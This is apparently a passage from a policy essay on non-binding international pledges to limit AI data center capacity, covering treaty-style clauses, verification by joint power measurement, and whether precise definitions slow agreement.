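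A numerical cap will not prevent disputes by itself. Scher and colleagues say such caps head off disputes over interpretation, and they cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit as a precedent. Under that treaty, the parties instead disagreed about how to measure the yield of a test.

### What a political text can contain

Negotiators can include most of a treaty's provisions in a pledge, as long as they state that the pledge is not legally binding and leave out anything that suggests it is, such as compulsory arbitration.

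| Clause | What it could say about data centers |
|---|---|
| Definitions | How to measure a site's capacity, when neighbouring buildings count as one site, and which stages of training to add together |
| Baseline data | A first list giving each site's location, owner and capacity on a fixed date |
| Consultation body | Named officials who meet twice a year, and within ten days of a request, but cannot issue rulings |
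| Grades of finding | Question, adherence concern and non-adherence, with the evidence that each requires |
| Correction period | Thirty days to correct a list, after which an omission counts as non-adherence |
| Exit notice | Ninety days' written notice with reasons, during which the lists continue |

The baseline could include a joint measurement, in which each state lets the other record the power use of one declared data center and compare it with a satellite estimate. If this reduced B's standard error from 250 megawatts to 100, the same 300-megawatt gap would be three standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one of 740 estimates. B would then have good reason to press A for an explanation even before finding a missing site.

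The correction period in the table is more lenient toward prompt corrections than the invented pledge is. That would encourage states to admit mistakes, but it would also let a government hide a site until somebody noticed. The drafters could limit the allowance to one omission a year.

A notice requirement cannot hold a state to a political commitment. Scher and colleagues want a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to remove or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves, which few governments would do even under a treaty. A shorter notice requirement would still be of some use, because it would give the other state time to prepare and make leaving without notice a breach that nobody could dispute.

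### Would so much detail defeat the purpose?

Governments choose informal pledges partly for speed, but negotiating this much detail could take years, as it did for SALT II. A government that must define an AI data center before it can promise anything may never make a pledge, or the technology may have changed by the time it does. States can also use precise thresholds to work out how to stay just below them.

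A political text saves time mainly because it needs no ratification and is easy to revise, and it keeps both advantages when its terms are precisely defined. Leaders could announce the pledge in one paragraph and give officials until the first exchange of lists to write a technical annex, which they could then update every year. If the definitions are left out, officials will have to argue about them after an accusation, when each side already knows which definition would clear it. To deal with states that stay just under the threshold, the text can keep a general right to ask about any worrying site, as paragraph 16 of the Vienna Document does for troops.

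The objection is stronger when leaders have only a few days to act, as Bush and Gorbachev felt they did in 1991, because a rough promise may then be better than none. Some governments can also agree only because the wording is vague, but they might do better to promise something simpler. If A and B cannot agree on what makes a data center an AI data center, they could declare every data center above 100 megawatts, including cryptocurrency mines. The lists would be longer, but B would not have to prove what the missing site was for.
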